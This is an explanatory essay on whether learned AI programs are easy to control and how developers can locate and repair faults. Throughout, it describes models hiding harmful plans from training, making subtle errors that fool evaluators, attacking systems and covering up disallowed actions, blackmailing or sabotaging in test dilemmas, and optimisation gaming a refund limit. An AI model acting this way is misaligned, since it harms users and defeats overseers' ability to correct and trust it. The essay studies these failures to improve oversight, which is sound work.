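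In a learned program, gradient-based correction works only inside the networks. For the rest of the program, someone has to find the faulty part and choose a suitable repair. This weakens a well-known argument that AI will be easy to control because developers can optimise it from the inside.

### The argument that AI is easy to control

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made the argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes its main passages. They contain five premises:

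1. Developers can read and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a human brain.
2. With this access, an optimisation algorithm can calculate which changes will produce a desired change in behaviour.
3. Parents and teachers can only work from outside, through example, reward and punishment. These crude methods work fairly well on most people, so direct optimisation should work better.
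4. If a network is secretly planning to harm people, gradient descent will weaken the plan, because the parameters behind it could do something more useful for the training score.
5. Developers can reset a network after each experiment and keep trying until they find a correction that works.

Pope and Belrose also expect networks to learn human values easily, and each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

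Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them. Pope answered in the comments that his argument was about optimisation, which controls a system better with access to its internals than without it, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works. Pope is right that backpropagation needs no such understanding. Byrnes likewise says that it might take decades to explain why a language model says "apple" and not "banana", but anyone with the weights can run gradient descent on them.

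Soares's other objection was that good behaviour during training says little about what a more capable system would do. He compared Pope and Belrose to people who train squirrels to reproduce well and conclude that smarter squirrels would never invent birth control. Humans invented it even though evolution had selected them for reproduction. Pope replied that evolution and machine learning work so differently that an outcome of one does not predict an outcome of the other. A commenter said one difference is that gradient descent evaluates every part of a system locally. Evolution can't, so it is slow to remove useless parts. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who commented on Byrnes's post, also thought that gradient descent makes it harder for a model to retain reasoning that does not help its training score.

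The fourth premise is the weakest. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that a capable system with almost any goal could work out that it needs a high score in training, and get one. Gradient descent would then make it better at scoring without changing the goal. This is mathematically possible because a parameter that doesn't affect the loss on the training examples has a derivative of zero. Pope and Belrose's argument requires that the harmful plan either lower the training score or use capacity that the network could put to better use. Nobody in the exchange showed that at least one of these will always be true.

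Marks was more worried about the score itself. If human evaluators reward answers that look good, a model can learn to make subtle errors that they miss, and better optimisation will reinforce this behaviour. A model might also learn to value having the thumbs-up button pressed instead of the user's satisfaction, because the two occur together during training.

They also disagreed about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Pope and Belrose count them as another way for people to control AI. Marks replied that a developer who wanted a model never to produce racist text, whatever the input, has failed if a user can get some with a little effort. Another commenter pointed out that a person carries out the jailbreak, not the AI. That is true, but the developer's correction still failed.

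Byrnes argued that the essay applies only to systems trained much like the language models of 2023. He noted that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, so not every learning process removes hidden plans. He added that if a system keeps learning after it is tested, the results apply only to an earlier version. Belrose "flatly" denied that the argument depends on language models. She wrote that it holds as long as developers align the system with some kind of white-box optimisation, not just incentives or prompts, and that they can include continued learning in their tests. A globally non-differentiable program may not meet the white-box condition.

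### How far corrections carry over

Pope and Belrose had little direct evidence in *AI is easy to control* about whether a correction in one situation carries over to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of examples.

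| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas much like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

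Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet training on them also improved the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

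These results support the second premise, since fine-tuning nearly eliminated a measured fault. But all these runs used gradient training, so the differences between them came from the examples. Gradient training fits a model to its examples, and many different models can fit the same ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by training models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on those documents.

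The program around a model also affects how it behaves. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this left a gap, and that in agent scenarios the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools didn't help with the tasks. A developer who corrects a model in chat should therefore test it again inside the program that will use it.

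Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most large language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. His colleague Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Developers can clearly correct behaviour they can measure, but the evidence does not show that the same training removes related behaviour they have not measured.

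### Which premises survive without an end-to-end gradient

Developers can still read and change every part of a learned program that they own. Ordinary code even gives them an advantage, because they can often change one rule and know which cases it will affect. Byrnes notes that when a conventional program such as the Linux kernel behaves oddly, its developers can usually explain why, often within minutes. Evolved code may be harder to explain, and developers cannot read or change an outside search engine at all.

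The second premise fails for the program as a whole. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file it should have kept. Backpropagation can't trace the deletion back through fifty rounds of commands and tool responses. But if the developer finds the model call that produced the delete command, they can write a better command and fine-tune the model on it. The gradient within that call is exact, but someone had to choose the call and write the replacement. A policy gradient avoids both tasks by scoring whole sessions, though it also penalises the good commands in a failed session.

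The fourth premise becomes even weaker. If a branch never runs during training, it has no effect on the score, so the score gives neither gradient descent nor search any signal to remove it. A search that favours short programs might delete it, but could just as easily delete a safety check that no test uses.

Repeated experiments are still possible, but they take more work because the developer has to restore the program's files, databases and any code it has written for itself, as well as the network's weights. Outside services may have changed since the fault occurred, so the developer also needs a record of their responses.

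#### Whether evolution strategies count as direct optimisation

Evolution strategies (ES) fall between the two sides of Belrose's contrast. ES changes the weights directly, as backpropagation does, but its only feedback is how well each attempt went, as with reward and punishment. That feedback doesn't identify which weights were responsible.

The difference matters most for rare faults. Suppose an agent leaks a password in one session out of 1,000, and ES scores each noisy copy on 200 sessions. If the noise has little effect on the leak, about 82% of the copies never leak the password, so their scores contain no information about how to prevent it. With backpropagation, the developer can calculate from a single recorded leak how every weight affected the probability of the leaked words. ES becomes more practical if the developer builds a test from situations that provoke the leak, but they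 first have to know which situations do.

ES also needs many more runs than backpropagation and can damage unrelated abilities. Still, a developer who uses ES has far more control than a parent or teacher, because they can try 30 changes from the same starting point and undo any that fail. The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, since ES gives more control than reward and punishment but less than backpropagation.

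*Why does gradient descent matter?*, a companion page to a later book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a trained AI as a mostly working answer that a simple optimiser found by trial and error. "Trial and error" describes ES better than backpropagation, which calculates the direction of each change. But the page's larger point, that no engineer chose the solution training produced, applies to both.

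### A repair procedure

1. **Reproduce the fault.** Save the input, the random seeds, the tool responses and the version of every part, then replay the session. If the fault appears only sometimes, measure how often. A fault that occurs in 10% of runs has almost a 5% chance of staying away for 29 runs in a row, so a few clean runs after a repair prove very little.
2. **Locate the faulty part.** Replay the session with one step changed at a time, using gradients inside the networks to narrow the search.
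3. **Choose a repair.** If a readable rule is wrong, edit the code. If a network misjudges many similar cases, fine-tune it. If the possible harm is serious or nobody can find the cause, add a constraint that blocks the bad result. Search for a new program only if the structure itself is unsuitable, because a search can change anything that the evaluator does not check.
4. **Run regression tests.** These are tests that the old version passed and the new version must pass too. Add tests for the fault itself, including some that played no part in the repair.

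Anthropic applied a similar standard when it had Claude develop ways to correct alignment failures in other models. It tested the methods on evaluations Claude had not seen while developing them, and excluded methods that reduced the models' general capabilities. A monitoring agent also read each method before it ran, which can catch an unacceptable repair before it uses any compute.

### Repairing the help-desk program

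With θ at 0.60, the help-desk program still sends a routine reply to "My password fails and I'm locked out", which scores 0.41. The program is deterministic, so one run reproduces the fault, and the inspection has already traced it to the network's scoring of the word "password".

The company's regression tests are the ten original messages and a request for a $150 refund, which is over the program's $100 limit. The results for fine-tuning and the new search are invented for illustration.

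| Repair | Wrong replies out of ten | $150 refund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | refused |
| Lower θ to 0.41 | 2 | refused |
| Add a branch for "locked out" | 0 | refused |
| Fine-tune the network on the one message | 1 | refused |
| Fine-tune it on varied password messages | 0 | refused |
| Search for a new program | 0 | paid |

Lowering θ is a poor repair, but its effect is predictable. It changes the table only for messages that score from 0.41 up to just below 0.60, and the company can list those messages from its logs without running the network again.

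The new search's program gets all ten replies right, but the search also deleted the refund limit. Its evaluator counted wrong replies and gave a small bonus for short programs. None of the ten messages asked for a refund, so deleting the limit shortened the program without adding any wrong replies. The company would have missed the deletion if it had tested only the replies. It could have prevented the deletion by marking the refund code as off limits to the search, as AlphaEvolve allows.

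A company can also run the old and new programs on, say, 10,000 past messages to look for side effects that its tests don't cover. If the programs act differently on 140 messages, someone can read those 140 and decide which program was right. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance, but the comparison can reveal only differences that the past messages trigger.

Fine-tuning on the one message raises its score above θ, but also raises the score of the routine message about changing a password, because the two share a word. Adding routine password messages to the training data teaches the network to tell the two kinds of message apart. The company then has to check θ again, since fine-tuning may have shifted other scores.

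Adding the "locked out" branch is the quickest repair, but it will miss a customer who writes "my account is blocked" and send an urgent reply to one who writes "I'm no longer locked out, thanks". Fine-tuning can cover more wordings, though its effects are harder to predict. The company could add the branch now and remove it once a fine-tuned network passes the tests without it.

If neither repair worked, the company could add a constraint that sends every message scoring between 0.40 and 0.60 to staff. This would prevent all the wrong replies in the test, but staff would have to answer three of the ten messages.

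### How repairs fail

A fault may have several causes. Suppose the urgent table has no entry for passwords, so the lookup falls back on the routine reply. When the company fine-tunes the network, the message gets a high score, but the customer still receives the routine reply. An engineer who looks only at the final reply might conclude that the fine-tuning failed and undo it. To avoid this, the engineer has to check each step's output separately or test repairs in combination, and a system with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs.

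The search makes random choices, so a new run can also return a very different program, with other branches and another threshold, even if the company changes only one test. The inspectors' findings about the old program may no longer apply, and any repair made by hand may disappear. The company can reduce this risk by starting the search from the repaired program and limiting how much the search can change. It can also write a regression test for every past repair, so that a program that undoes one gets a lower score.

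Some repairs fit only the test that revealed the fault. GenProg's sorting program, which always returned an empty list, is an extreme case. Kutasov and colleagues' training on test-like dilemmas is a less obvious one, because the model did behave better in those dilemmas. Such a repair can leave the developer worse off, since the test no longer reveals a problem that remains elsewhere. The developer's held-out tests should therefore include some that check for the same fault in a different form.

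A network can also cancel the effect of an edited rule if its training continues. Suppose the company thinks too many customers get urgent replies, so it raises θ from 0.60 to 0.70. It then trains the scoring network on customer ratings, which are higher for urgent replies. This training favours higher scores, so after a while as many messages as before may pass the threshold, even though the code still contains the new rule.

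The refund limit could fail in the same way. Some runs will happen to pay two refunds of $75 instead of one of $150. If the company rewards the program for satisfied customers, those runs earn a high reward, so training makes split refunds more common, even though every payment stays below $100. The company could freeze the network after editing the rule, or repeat the regression tests after every round of training. It should also limit the total refunded to each customer, because that is the amount it wanted to control.
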